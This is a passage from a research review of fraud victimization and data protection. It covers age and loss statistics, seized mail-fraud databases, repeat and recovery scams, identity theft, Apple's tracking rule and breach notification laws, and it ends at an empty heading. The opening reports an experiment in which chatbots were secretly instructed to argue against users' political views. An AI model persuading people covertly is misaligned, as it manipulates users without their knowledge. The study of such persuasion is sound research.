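Even much longer contact has little effect if the model never argues its case openly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they instructed some of the chatbots to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their mind.

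Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, and a single conversation with open persuasion moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would shift the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The hidden persuasion had a small effect partly because basic income never came up in conversation for 40% of the people whose chatbot was trying to persuade them.

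A scammer doesn't have this problem, because they can bring up investments whenever they like and eventually make an open request. Because it is open, that request resembles the single conversation that worked. The weeks of friendly chat may matter mainly because they get the victim to listen to it, though no experiment has tested this with money at stake.

The evidence is better that a conversation persuades more than a message someone only reads. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation changed political opinions 41% more than a written message with GPT-4o, and 52% more with GPT-4.5. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages, so the size of the gain probably depends on how the conversation works.

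Scammers also collect personal data during conversations. Compound workers told Gressel and colleagues that they had to learn a target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few chats, and that their team then decided whether the person was worth pursuing. A stolen customer file could provide several of these details before the first message.

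## Who is defrauded, and who is defrauded repeatedly

Most of what is known about fraud victims comes from complaints, which reflect who complains as well as who is deceived. The evidence on mail fraud is better because US postal investigators seized the customer records of four large operations. Most people in these records paid more than once, and a small group who paid many times supplied most of the money.

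### Age and losses in complaint data

People aged 60 or over filed 201,266 complaints with the FBI in 2025 and reported losing $7.75 billion, an average of $38,500 each, according to Security Point Break's *Fraud, Not Hacking, Drove 2025 Cyber Losses*. Fox News reports that people in their 30s and 40s filed more complaints, but AARP's *New FBI Report* (2026) puts their losses lower, at $4.6 billion.

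The older group's reported losses rose 59% in a year, while total reported losses rose 26%, so the group's share of the total rose from about 29% to 37%.

A few very large losses pull the average up. About 6% of the older complainants lost more than $100,000, but in the FTC's data for 2024, the median loss for people aged 80 or over was only a little over $1,600. Large losses don't prove that older people are easier to deceive. Many have retirement savings, so fraudsters can take more from them. Investment fraud alone cost people over 60 $3.52 billion.

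Older people report losing money to fraud less often than younger people do. The FTC suggests they may be better at avoiding a loss, or more inclined to report a scam that cost them nothing. An older person who hangs up on someone posing as a sheriff and then files a report appears in the data as a target who lost no money.

AARP, citing FTC data, puts reported fraud losses for 2025 at $4.3 billion for people aged 50 or over and $2.3 billion for younger adults. Many reports lack a usable age, which is presumably why these figures add up to only $6.6 billion of the $15.9 billion reported.

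Surveys have a similar weakness, because many victims don't say that they paid. DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, surveyed households that had mailed money to fraudsters, identified from envelopes that postal inspectors had intercepted. More than a third of respondents aged 60 or over reported no fraud in the past year. Some may have paid more than a year earlier, and in some homes a different person may have filled in the form. Even so, a survey of the general public would have counted these people as non-victims.

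Comparisons by age also depend on whether they account for other differences between the groups. In a European survey described in *Consumer Fraud against Older Adults in Digital Society*, people aged 65 or over were less likely than younger people to have suffered fraud in the previous two years. After the researchers controlled for internet use and other factors, the result reversed, and people aged 18 to 34 had 34% lower odds of having been defrauded than the oldest group. Older people in the survey seem to have suffered less fraud partly because they spent less time online, where much of it happens.

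Police Professional's *Who fraudsters really target* (2026) describes a recent review of decades of research, which concludes that victims are often younger, better educated and more financially sophisticated than people assume. This is compatible with the FBI figures, because a group can include many of the victims without losing most of the money.

### What the seized databases contain

Fraudulent mailers use the same kind of software as honest companies to track their customers. The U.S. Postal Inspection Service, which investigates crimes that use the mail, seized databases from four operations that ran between 1999 and 2018. Two sold psychic readings and two ran fake sweepstakes and lotteries. The databases listed the name and address of each person who paid and the date and amount of every payment.

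Langton, Preble and colleagues (2023), in *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention*, merged the four:

| Operation | Type | Years | Americans who paid | Money taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Duval | Psychic | 1999–2014 | 918,126 | $184.6 million |
| Maria Rochefort | Psychic | 2000–2014 | 217,624 | $32.8 million |
| Fennel-Kern | Sweepstakes | 2000–2018 | 128,750 | $17.5 million |
| Data Matrix | Sweepstakes and lottery | 2005–2018 | 462,255 | $112.2 million |

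Misspelled names and changing address formats made it hard to tell when two records belonged to the same person. The researchers labeled pairs of records as the same person or different people, then trained a program on these examples to match the rest. When they checked samples by hand, about 0.4% of the people it identified were two or more people combined, and it had missed at least 2.9% of the true matches. The counts of repeat victims are therefore slightly low.

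The merged file covers 1,383,755 people, who made 11.9 million payments worth $347 million. It leaves out another $49.3 million in payments to Data Matrix that the researchers couldn't link to a name.

### Chronic victims

About 62% of the people in the file paid more than once. *Using Scammers' Data* (Langton, Deliema and colleagues, 2024) defines chronic victims as people who responded more than 20 times. They made up 8.8% of the victims and supplied 62% of the money. The figures for the middle group in this table are the totals minus the other two groups.

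| Number of payments | Share of victims | Average total loss | Share of all money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | $22 | 3% |
| 2 to 20 | about 53% | about $160 | about 35% |
| More than 20 | 9% | $1,771 | 62% |

Chronic victims lost more because they paid far more often, 59 times on average. Their payments averaged about $30, close to the average for everyone. In the sweepstakes scams, the first payment averaged $24 and payments after the twentieth averaged $25. Payments to the psychics rose from $20 to $32 at the second payment, then slowly to about $37.

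On average, the second payment came 201 days after the first, while people who had already paid more than 20 times waited only 20 days before paying again. Some victims probably speed up, but the average would shrink even if nobody did, because the first gap includes people who paid only twice in ten years, and only frequent payers reach a twenty-first payment.

A bank or a relative could easily miss these losses, because a $25 check every few weeks doesn't look like fraud, and even 59 such checks total less than $2,000.

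### Age and the chance of paying again

Only the two psychic operations asked for dates of birth, supposedly to give a more accurate reading, so the analysis by age covers 960,295 people. People in their 80s made up less than 15% of the victims but lost nearly 30% of the money, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers' Own Records* (2025). *Older Victims of Mass Marketing Scams* (DeLiema and Langton, 2021), an early analysis of the data, found that the 10,000 most frequent payers had each responded between 82 and 562 times and were about 78 years old.

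*Fraud victimization across the lifespan* (DeLiema, Langton and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect of age with a survival model, which estimates how long it takes until a person's next payment. The model can include people who never paid again by counting the time they went without paying. Each time somebody pays, it compares that person's age with the ages of everyone who could have paid at that point but didn't. From these comparisons it estimates how much higher or lower the risk of paying again is for each age group.

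The researchers used a Prentice-Williams-Peterson survival model, which treats each repeat payment as a separate event and compares people only with others who have paid the same number of times. An ordinary survival model would compare a person who had already paid 50 times with one who had paid once.

Compared with victims in their 50s, those in their 70s and 80s had a 9% higher risk of paying again, and those aged 18 to 29 had a 24% lower risk.

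A 9% difference in risk compounds because it applies again after every payment. Across all ages, 62% of victims paid a second time, and about 14% of those went on to pay more than 20 times. That pattern would result if about 90% of people paid again after each payment from the second onward. In a survival model, a 9% higher risk means raising the share who don't pay again to the power of 1.09. The share who stop after the first payment falls from 38% to about 35%, and the share who stop at each later step falls from about 9.8% to 7.9%. Over 20 steps, the share of all victims who become chronic victims, paying more than 20 times, rises from 8.8% to about 14%. This is a rough calculation that uses the average for all ages as the rate for people in their 50s.

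*Aging and Mass Marketing Fraud* (DeLiema, Langton and colleagues, 2024) found that older repeat victims did not pay again sooner than those in their 50s, contrary to the researchers' expectations. People in their 60s and 70s were more likely than those in their 50s to fall for both psychic and sweepstakes scams, while those over 80 were less likely. The oldest victims' heavy losses therefore seem to come mainly from paying repeatedly for the same kind of scam.

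### What the databases leave out

The databases contain only people who paid. Nobody knows how many letters the operations sent, who received them, or how many recipients threw them away. The National Institute of Justice, which funded the research, concludes that older adults are more likely than younger ones to become victims of mail fraud, and victims were 61 on average when they first paid. But the institute acknowledges that this could be because older people answer such letters more readily or because the mailers sent them more letters. The result about paying again is firmer because it compares victims with one another, though mailers may also have written more often to older victims.

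The databases also cover only four operations, so a person who appears once may have paid many other mailers whose records nobody seized. They include no online or telephone scams, and they end in 2018. A typical payment was around $30, while the average loss per complaint to the FBI from people over 60 is now more than a thousand times that. People who move their savings to a fake trading platform may do so in a few large transfers, so the pattern of many small payments may not apply to the frauds that now cost the most.

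### Why the same people pay again

Repeat victimization has two main explanations. Some people may be more susceptible than others, for instance because they are lonely, in debt or losing their memory, and would answer more scams whatever the criminals did. Criminologists call this risk heterogeneity. Alternatively, the first payment may itself raise the risk of another, because it puts the person on a list and brings more scam attempts, which criminologists call state dependence.

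The two can produce identical records. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 households each get ten scam letters a year. If 100 of them are easily persuaded and answer three letters in ten, they make 300 payments. The other 900 answer one letter in a hundred and make 90 payments.

Suppose instead that all 1,000 households are alike and answer one letter in a hundred. In the first year, about 100 of them pay. The next year, the mailers send each of those households 300 letters, which brings in 300 payments, while the other 900 households again make 90. In both cases, a database of payments would show a tenth of the households making about three-quarters of the payments, so only a count of the letters sent to each household could distinguish them.

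Mailers certainly target people who have paid before, since US prosecutors have convicted companies and employees for selling them those people's names. Langton and colleagues interviewed three former victims and two adult children of victims, most of whom described three to five scam letters arriving every day. Those who stopped answering said the letters soon dropped off, and one said a scammer stopped writing after one or two unanswered letters. Five interviews can't show how common this is, but they fit the second explanation, since a person's susceptibility would not affect what arrives in the mail.

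The four databases offer mixed evidence on whether names circulate freely among mailers. About 81% of victims appeared in only one database, so most recorded repeat payments went to an operation the victim had already paid. Free circulation might have produced more overlap, although four operations are only a small part of the trade.

Repeat victims also keep paying for years. Payments that postal inspectors intercepted between July 2021 and January 2023 came from 2,857 different usable addresses. About 70% of these addresses were already in the four operations' old databases, though all four had closed by 2018. The victims may have remained susceptible, or the lists may have stayed in circulation after the companies closed.

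In *It Happened Again*, Snyder and Golladay compared one-time and repeat victims in a US government survey on financial fraud. They found some support for state dependence, the idea that being defrauded makes a person more likely to be defrauded again, and less for risk heterogeneity, the idea that repeat victims were more susceptible to begin with. Surveys are a weak way to decide between the two, however, because they measure only some of the traits that might make a person susceptible.

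The best evidence for susceptibility comes from studies that measure a trait before the fraud. Leguizamon, Lichtenburg and Mosqueda used a long-running survey of older Americans that asked in 2018 how financially vulnerable they felt. People who felt more vulnerable had 62% higher odds of reporting a fraud in 2022. Because the feeling was measured first, the later fraud is unlikely to have caused it, but an earlier fraud might have both caused the feeling and put the person on a list of targets.

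Susceptibility isn't completely fixed, since a series of mailed warnings cut repeat victimization by 22% in a randomized trial (Langton and DeLiema, 2025, *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign*). Repeat victimization probably results partly from susceptibility and partly from criminals pursuing people who have already paid. The evidence that criminals do this is solid, but no study has measured how much repeat victimization it causes. The fraudulent mailers knew how many letters they sent to each household, and a database of those counts would help answer this question more than another survey.

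### Loneliness, income and living alone

*Who Experiences Mass Marketing Fraud in America?* (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of people whose payments to fraudsters were intercepted, gives the fullest picture of repeat victims. The researchers wrote to 4,081 addresses, enclosing a $2 bill, and 934 people answered. Their average age was 74, nearly half lived alone, and about half had household incomes under $50,000. Inspectors had traced between 1 and 168 payments to each of them.

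The survey had no comparison group of non-victims, so it cannot establish that living alone or being poor makes people vulnerable to fraud. Many people in their 70s live alone on modest incomes. The survey can show which victims reported more frauds than others. DeLiema and colleagues analyzed how often the 823 respondents aged 60 or over had paid in response to five kinds of scam in the past year, holding other characteristics constant.

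| Characteristic | Difference in number of frauds reported | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bought both lottery and scratch-off tickets (compared with neither) | +50% | +23% to +82% |
| Loneliness, per point on a 3-point scale | +46% | +28% to +67% |
| Risky routines, such as answering unknown callers, per point on a 4-point scale | +44% | +26% to +65% |
| Couldn't raise $2,000 in an emergency | +30% | +5% to +61% |
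| Willingness to take financial risks, per point on a 5-point scale | +14% | +7% to +22% |
| Online activity, per point on a 4-point scale | −14% | −24% to −3% |
| Aged 80 or over (compared with 60s) | +6% | −17% to +35% |
| Living with others | +2% | −18% to +26% |
| Income under $50,000 | −13% | −32% to +11% |

The last three differences could easily be due to chance. Feeling lonely and having no money for an emergency were associated with more frauds in this group, but living alone and having a low income were not. Neither how often people talked to friends and family nor whether they asked people they trusted for financial advice made a clear difference.

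The interviews suggest why having other people around may not protect victims. Victims often told nobody about the letters because they were embarrassed, wanted to wait until the prize arrived or didn't want anyone to talk them out of it. One suspected fraud but kept paying because daydreaming about winning was so enjoyable. Another estimated a total loss of $50,000 to $60,000.

The results also depend on how researchers measure severity. *Assessing Financial Victimization Severity Among Older Victims of Mass Marketing Scams* (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2025) counted the kinds of fraud and financial abuse each person reported, and found that social isolation and low education went with greater severity. *Self-Reported Fraud Versus Observed Victimization Incidents* (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used the payments that inspectors had intercepted. On that measure, buying lottery tickets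 and a taste for financial risk still went with greater severity, as did less contact with other people, but loneliness no longer stood out. The finding about loneliness therefore depends on what victims remember and are willing to admit, and long-term victims may also have become lonely because of the fraud.

The evidence on income is similarly mixed. In the seized databases, people from poorer neighborhoods were less likely to pay repeatedly than people from better-off ones, possibly because a person needs spare money to keep paying a psychic for years.

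### Recovery scams

In a recovery scam, a criminal contacts someone who has already lost money and offers to get it back, usually for a fee. Some pose as a law firm. *Why Scammers Target Victims of Previous Fraud for Their Next Score*, an advice page from the bank Synovus, describes others who pretend to be staff of the FBI's complaint center and claim to have found part of the money.

In recovery fraud, the first fraud clearly leads to the second, because an offer to recover money makes sense only to someone who has lost it. The offer also needs very specific data. A caller who knows that a woman lost $40,000 on a particular fake trading site in March sounds like an investigator, since few people other than the victim, the police and the thieves would know that. The thieves can use this information themselves or sell it.

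The FBI received 10,516 complaints in 2025 about recovery scams involving cryptocurrency, with losses of $1.4 billion, according to Security Point Break. That is about $133,000 per complaint, more than the $117,000 average for cryptocurrency investment fraud. Some complainants may have included their original loss in the total, since it seems unlikely that people regularly lose more trying to recover their money than others lost on the original investment. The number of complaints is a better measure of the problem's scale, though it leaves out victims who reported the first fraud but were too ashamed to report a second.

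### Who suffers identity theft

Identity theft seems to fall on a different group of people. In *The costs of financial fraud victimization* (2024), Hamdi, a researcher at the credit bureau Equifax, and the university economists Kalda and Sovich studied the credit files of all US borrowers, about 306 million people. They found that 26 million had put an identity theft alert on their file between 2010 and 2022. Victims were more likely than other people to be young, have a low income and have a poor credit history.

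More than six million victims disputed at least one account when they placed the alert. On average they disputed two accounts with a combined debt of $28,278. Half of the disputed accounts were credit cards, and about 14% were student loans, which thieves can obtain by enrolling at a university in someone else's name.

The average victim took three years to discover the fraud. More than a quarter seem to have found out only when they applied for credit. By then the thief had often stopped paying, leaving unpaid debt on the victim's record.

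Hamdi and colleagues measured the damage with a difference-in-differences method, comparing how victims' finances changed after the theft with how other people's changed over the same period. They dated each theft from the opening of the first disputed account and compared victims with people who had similar credit scores, ages and debts just before it. Victims' credit scores fell by more than 10 points relative to the others and stayed lower for over two years. Lenders turned victims down more often, and victims' bankruptcy rate rose by 64% relative to the average. The effects were stronger for people with low incomes.

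The estimate of $244 per victim in 2018 covered unrecovered money, expenses and time. It left out harms such as being refused a mortgage because a stranger opened a credit card in the victim's name and didn't pay the bill. Many victims get their money back from a bank, but a refund doesn't help those who were refused a mortgage.

The size of these effects is uncertain because borrowers file the alerts and disputes themselves. Someone in financial trouble has a reason to blame a bad debt on a thief, and is also more likely to be poor and to go bankrupt. False claims would therefore exaggerate both the link with low income and the harm from fraud. A seven-year alert requires a report to the police or another agency, which should deter some false claims. People with seven-year alerts looked much like those with one-year alerts, which anybody can request, and this somewhat eases the concern.

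The contrast with the mail-fraud victims makes sense, because someone who opens a card in another person's name takes the lender's money, while a scammer needs a victim who has money to send.

### What cheap personalization might change

No study has compared victims before and after criminals began using language models, so any answer about how easier personalization will affect who is defrauded, and how often, is an inference. FBI complaint data show little difference by age so far. AARP reports that people over 60 accounted for $352 million of the $893 million in losses tagged as AI-related. This is 39%, close to their 37% share of all losses, although the tag records only whether a complaint mentioned AI.

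The number of victims will probably grow most among people whom fraudsters used to ignore. When a tailored message costs a few cents, it is worth approaching people who are unlikely to respond, including many younger people whose purchases and app use are already in leaked files. Many of the new losses would be small.

Older people and repeat victims will probably still lose most of the money. Older people have more savings, and the European survey suggests that they have suffered less fraud partly because they use the internet less. That protection will fade as more of them go online. They may also respond more to tailoring, as people aged 46 or over did in the experiment with political messages, though this is weak evidence about fraud. An AI phishing test on older volunteers included no younger people, so it can't show whether older people are more susceptible.

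AI personalization may affect repeat victims most. The psychic operations knew how often each customer had paid and how much. A criminal with such records could use a language model to write to each person about whatever worked before, such as a prize to leave to the grandchildren, and to keep the correspondence going at almost no cost. If paying once brings more attempts, cheaper and better attempts would make the first payment more dangerous. If people are defrauded repeatedly mostly because they remain susceptible, they would still pay more often, because they would receive more messages that suit them.

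Personalization could draw in new victims and increase the losses of those who have already paid. How the losses will divide between the two groups is hard to predict. The first sign of a shift may be complaints about small losses, which victims are the least likely to report.

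## Reducing the data that fraudsters can get

Criminals can personalize a message only with facts they can get, so one defense is to make fewer facts available. Companies can practice data minimization, which means collecting, sharing and keeping no more personal data than a purpose needs. Governments can make companies report leaks or delete records on request. Only one careful study has tracked fraud complaints when a large flow of behavioral data shrank. More studies cover breach notification laws, but they measure identity theft rather than scams.

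### Apple's tracking rule

Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a code unique to the device. Until 2021, a shopping app, a game and a weather app could all pass this code to the same data company along with their records, and the company could combine the records into one profile. On April 26, 2021, Apple began requiring apps to get the user's permission before reading the code. By March 2022, only 17% of iPhone users had agreed.

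Bian and colleagues used this change to test whether less tracking leads to less fraud. They argue that fraudsters need recent data that they can link across sources, and that the rule made such data harder to get.

No data set shows which fraud victims own iPhones, so the researchers compared zip codes. They estimated the share of phones in each US zip code that were iPhones from the phones that visited its shops and banks, using records from SafeGraph, a location data company. The average share was 46%. They then counted the complaints about financial products from each zip code to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) for each month from January 2019 to June 2022.

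Places with many iPhones are richer and better educated, so comparing their complaints directly with those of other places would be misleading. A difference-in-differences design instead compares how much complaints changed in each place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two zip codes in the same county have iPhone shares of 40% and 50%. Before the rule, they have 5 and 6 complaints a month per 100,000 residents. Afterward, the first has 8, a rise of 60%. The same percentage rise would bring the second to 9.6, but it has only 9. That gap of about 6% is the estimated effect of the rule.

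The researchers did this for all zip codes at once with the following equation:

complaints per 1,000 residents = exp(zip code's usual level + county's level that month + β × iPhone share × after)

The term "after" is 0 before May 2021 and 1 from then on. The estimate of β is −0.621, so 10 more percentage points of iPhone share multiply complaints by exp(−0.0621), or about 0.94. Bian and colleagues report a 6.1% reduction for a typical difference in iPhone share, about 10 points. Because 83% of iPhone users refused tracking, a 10-point increase in iPhone share adds 8.3 points of people who refused. The reduction per 10 points of refusals is therefore 6.1% / 0.83, or 7.3%.

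The design is valid only if complaints in the two kinds of places would have followed the same trend without the rule. Their trends matched for the nine quarters before the rule. A gap opened within about two months of the rule and then widened.

### The estimate of money saved

Bian and colleagues also estimate that the rule prevents about $274 million in fraud losses a year. They start from the $6 billion in losses that consumers reported to the FTC's complaint network for 2021. In that network, complaints involving a loss fell by 1.1% for each 10 points of iPhone share, and about half of American smartphones are iPhones:

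1.1% × 5 × 83% × $6 billion = $274 million

The 83% probably doesn't belong in this calculation. The 1.1% already comes from comparing places by iPhone share, which includes owners who allowed tracking. Without the 83%, the result is $330 million.

The uncertainty in the 1.1% estimate matters more. The estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the data are consistent with anything from no saving to about twice the estimated saving. The calculation also assumes that dollar losses fall in proportion to the number of complaints. Complaints about losses of $1,000 or more fell by 1.8%, which suggests that the saving could be larger.

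### A change in the opposite direction

If less data sharing reduces fraud, more sharing should increase it. In 2016 the Federal Communications Commission adopted rules that would have required internet providers to get customers' consent before using or sharing sensitive data such as browsing history. Congress repealed the rules in March 2017, before they took effect.

Bian and colleagues scored each zip code by how much data its internet providers' apps collect, weighted by the providers' local market shares. After the repeal, complaints rose 3.9% to 5.7% more in zip codes with a score one standard deviation higher. A second score, based on how many outside companies' data-sharing tools the apps contain, gave similar results.

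This supports the main result, but it is weaker evidence. The rules never took effect, so the test depends on providers having limited their data collection while they expected the rules. The data collection score comes from the privacy labels in Apple's App Store, which began in December 2020, so it describes the providers more than three years after the repeal. When the researchers added up data collection across all of a provider's apps instead of averaging it, the rise within counties shrank to a little over 2% and could have been due to chance.

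The Equifax breach also became public in 2017 and set off a surge of complaints. If people in areas served by the largest providers reacted to it more strongly, some of that surge would look like an effect of the repeal. The researchers find that complaints began to diverge soon after the repeal, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

### Which complaints fell

Apple's rule should reduce fraud that depends on personal data without affecting other complaints, and the results roughly match this. For a typical difference in iPhone share, complaints about credit reports fell by 5.5% and complaints about debt collection by 5.7%. Complaints about student loans and mortgages showed no clear change, although the mortgage estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of the same size.

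In the FTC's identity theft database, the number of reports containing words such as "fraud", "theft" or "data breach" fell by 7.2%, while the number of other reports did not change. But the word list also includes "incorrect", "wrong" and "missing", so a complaint about a clerical error would count as data-related.

The fall was also larger where local banks and internet providers collected more data through their apps. Companies with an app became less likely to suffer a cyber incident than companies without one, by 4.9 percentage points a month. This effect is surprisingly large, because the average rate was only 9.7% and an intruder who copies a customer database doesn't need advertising identifiers. The incidents include privacy violations as well as break-ins, which may explain some of the fall.

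Bian and colleagues also looked for signs that data was scarcer for criminals. They counted posts on 38 dark web forums, using topics such as drugs and weapons as a comparison group. Posts about Apple devices fell by 34% relative to these topics. Posts about identity theft, data breaches and similar subjects fell by about 21%, which could be chance. Posts about malware, which doesn't depend on personal data, hardly changed.

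Prices for data that probably came from mobile apps rose by about 60% relative to other goods, as did prices for financial information. These results come from two snapshots of the market, in 2020 and 2023, and many other things could have changed prices in between. The researchers call the dark web evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

### How large the effect is

Complaints are an imperfect measure of fraud. About half of the CFPB complaints concern the three large credit bureaus, often because of wrong information in a credit report. Some of these errors come from identity theft and others are ordinary mistakes. The estimate also changes considerably with the complaints counted and the factors held constant:

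| Complaints counted | Change for a typical difference in iPhone share |
|---|---|
| CFPB, main estimate | −6.1% |
| CFPB, without the three credit bureaus | −4.1% |
| CFPB, allowing for local income, unemployment and education | −3.4% |
| FTC identity theft reports | −2.5% |
| All reports in the FTC's complaint network | −1.1% |
| CFPB, period extended to the end of 2024 | −10.0% |

The third row matters because iPhone owners differ from other people. The study overlapped with the pandemic, when relief payments attracted a great deal of fraud. If this fraud hit poorer areas harder in 2021, complaints there would have grown faster, and the rule would appear to have protected places with more iPhones. The researchers found no similar gap when they repeated the analysis as if the rule had begun at the time of earlier relief payments. Still, adjusting for local incomes and jobs cuts the estimate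 almost in half.

The main estimate also seems too large. If the same relationship held down to places with no iPhones, Apple's rule would have cut CFPB complaints by about a quarter in an average zip code, which is a lot for a restriction on advertising codes. The estimate in a June 2023 draft of the study was about 3% for every 10% of people who refuse tracking, less than half the current 7.3%.

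Another possibility is that criminals who lost track of iPhone users targeted Android users instead, which would widen the gap between places without reducing total fraud. Bian and colleagues point out that the effect was strongest where iPhones were most common, whereas switching between neighbors should show up most where there are many Android users. This is evidence against switching within a zip code, but fraudsters may have turned to other zip codes.

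It is also unclear how far the rule reduced the data that apps hold. In a study updated in July 2026, Kesler followed 580,000 apps for four years after the rule. He found that data collection went up, according to PPC Land, a news site about digital advertising. This seems to conflict with the claim by Bian and colleagues that the rule reduced the volume of data collected. Their other claim, that the rule made records harder to link, could still hold, but apps that collect more data can also expose more in a breach.

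The main period ends in June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT. The estimate for the period extended to 2024 is larger, which could mean that restricting data helps more now that criminals can use AI. But places with many iPhones could also have diverged from others for unrelated reasons. The researchers prefer the shorter period because their figures for iPhone shares date from before the rule and become less accurate with time.

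The EFF, a US digital rights group, welcomed an early version of the study as the first significant research to connect more privacy with less fraud. It also objected to its use of data from SafeGraph, which the EFF accuses of collecting location data unethically. In the early version, the effect was stronger for women, minorities and younger people.

The study is the best evidence that restricting behavioral data reduces fraud. The effect seems more likely to be a few percent than 6% or 7%. Complaints about credit reports and debts fell most, which suggests that the fraud reduced was identity theft. Browsing and purchase records should be more useful for scams than for identity theft, yet the evidence that scams fell is weaker. This may be because tracking data help criminals link identifiers from different leaks, or because CFPB complaints cover few scams.

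### Laws that make companies report breaches

In 2003, California became the first US state to require companies to tell people when their data leaked. By 2018, all 50 states had such a law. Lawmakers hoped that people who received a notice would protect themselves, and that companies would improve their security to avoid having to send one.

States passed their disclosure laws at different times. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, used this variation to compare identity theft reports to the FTC before and after each law, allowing for lasting differences between states and for national changes from year to year. Reports fell by 6.1%.

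Bisogni and Asghari (2020), in *More Than a Suspect*, repeated the analysis with later data and a model that lets each state have its own level of identity theft but assumes that the levels are not very different. They found a smaller fall, which could be zero.

*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) compares each state with a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of states without the law, with weights chosen so that its past reports match the state's. The estimated effect is the gap in reports that opens between the two after the law.

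| Study | Years covered | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|---|
| Romanosky and colleagues | 2002–2009 | −6.1% |
| Bisogni and Asghari | 2005–2017 | −2.5%, give or take 3 points |
| Kesari | 2000–2020 | −5.55% |

Bisogni and Asghari think the effect shrank because a company that operates nationally tends to adopt one procedure for all its customers. By 2008, 40 states, home to 84% of American firms, had a notification law, so later laws changed little. They also note that breaches cause only some identity theft. If the share is 11%, as one industry survey found, a 2.5% fall in all identity theft would be a 23% fall in breach-related identity theft. That figure probably overstates the laws' effect, because many victims don't know how the thief got their data, so the true share may be higher than 11%.

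Kesari's estimate of 5.55% is uncertain. Kesari's summary of the results gives no margin of error, reports rose after some states passed their laws, and Kesari writes that there is little evidence that the basic requirement had an effect. Other researchers whom Kesari discusses found no fall in either breaches or identity theft reports. All of these studies are limited because only a small part of identity theft is reported to the FTC.

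### What makes a notification law work better

State laws differ, and Kesari estimated the effect of each provision separately. Reports fell by 9.6% where companies also had to notify a state regulator, and by 9.3% where the law set a deadline for telling customers. They fell by 11.5% where companies had to report the theft of encrypted data if the thief also got the key. Giving customers the right to sue was associated with a fall of only 3.4%.

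Reports rose by 4.9% in states where companies had to send notices even when they judged the risk to be low. People may pay less attention to notices if they get too many, as critics warned early on. But Kesari notes that Sullivan and Maniff, using data up to 2015, found the opposite for deadlines, encryption rules and the exception for low-risk breaches, so the research doesn't settle which provisions work.

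The threat of losing customers seems to do little to improve companies' security. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) examined a large breach at a US retailer, comparing revenue at 302 stores over the 20 weeks around the announcement, and found no decline. The study covers a single company, but its result fits Kesari's finding that the provisions most likely to help are those that get information to people who can act on it. A shop's customers may not know which rival is safer, or may not care.

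American breach notification laws are poorly suited to behavioral data. According to Romanosky and colleagues, they generally define personal information as a name together with something like a driver's license, passport or card number, so a company that lost only a list of names, email addresses and hotel stays might not have to tell anyone. European law covers any information about an identifiable person. No known study has measured whether breach notices reduce scams in either place.

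### Data brokers

Some criminals have bought the data they needed. Bian and colleagues describe the FTC's case against Ideal Financial Solutions, a company that bought Social Security and bank account numbers taken from people's payday loan applications, then took money from their accounts without permission. The FTC also reached settlements with the brokers who had sold the data. Such cases punish brokers after the harm is done, whereas a deletion law is meant to reduce the data they hold beforehand.

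California's Delete Act, passed in 2023, created a single website where residents can ask every registered data broker to delete their records. The site opened in January 2026. Since August 1, 2026, brokers have had to check it for new requests at least every 45 days and keep deleting new data about the people who made them. Previously, a person had to find each broker and write to it separately.

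The law covers only brokers, so a hotel chain can keep its guests' booking records, which a breach would still expose. The law also exempts public records and much of the data that credit reporting and financial privacy laws cover. It has no effect on copies that criminals already have.

It could help more against sales like those Epsilon and KBM made to mail fraudsters, because those lists of names came from marketing databases. But the people who most need protection, such as mail-fraud victims in their 70s, may be the least likely to use a website. Brokers have had to process requests for only four months, and no known study has measured its effect on fraud.

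In December 2024, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed a rule that would have treated many data brokers like credit bureaus. Brokers could have sold financial details, such as a person's income or credit history, only for legally permitted purposes. The bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025. The rule focused on financial data and identifying details, so it would have done less to restrict sales of purchase and browsing records.

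### Data that have already leaked

Once a bank issues a new card number or a customer changes a password, the stolen one stops working. A Social Security number is harder to replace, so the usual protection is to limit what a thief can do with it.

A credit freeze hides a person's credit file from lenders. A fraud alert is weaker because lenders can still see the file, though they must take extra steps to check who is applying. Freezes have been free throughout the United States since 2018, but people must request one from each of the three credit bureaus and lift it whenever they want to borrow.

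Credit freezes are most useful against thieves who open new accounts, which can do lasting damage because victims take years on average to notice them. But most American identity theft involves accounts the victim already has, which a freeze doesn't protect. A freeze may also not stop a thief from taking out a federal student loan in the victim's name, because most of these loans require no credit check. It does nothing against scams, because the victims send their own money.

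Past behavior can't be replaced like a leaked card number, but people can change how much they trust a caller who knows about it. In the earlier hotel example, guests who didn't know about the leak were far too sure that a caller with the right dates was genuine. A notice that named the leaked bookings would let them correct this mistake, whereas a notice that "some personal information" had leaked would be too vague to help.

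The notice also has to arrive in time. Frontier Economics cites an estimate that companies take more than six months on average to detect a breach, and by then most of the stays in the file will be over. Bian and colleagues argue that stolen data lose their value quickly. This is true of a live location or an upcoming trip, but other behavioral data can remain useful for much longer. Many people in the seized mail-fraud databases were still sending money to fraudsters years after those operations closed.

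Deleting old records is safer than keeping them. A hotel chain that deletes bookings after one year exposes far fewer stays in a breach than one that keeps them for ten. Deletion reduces the number of people at risk but does little for those with recent bookings, who are the easiest to deceive. No known study has compared fraud among customers of companies with short and long retention periods.

### Removing public information

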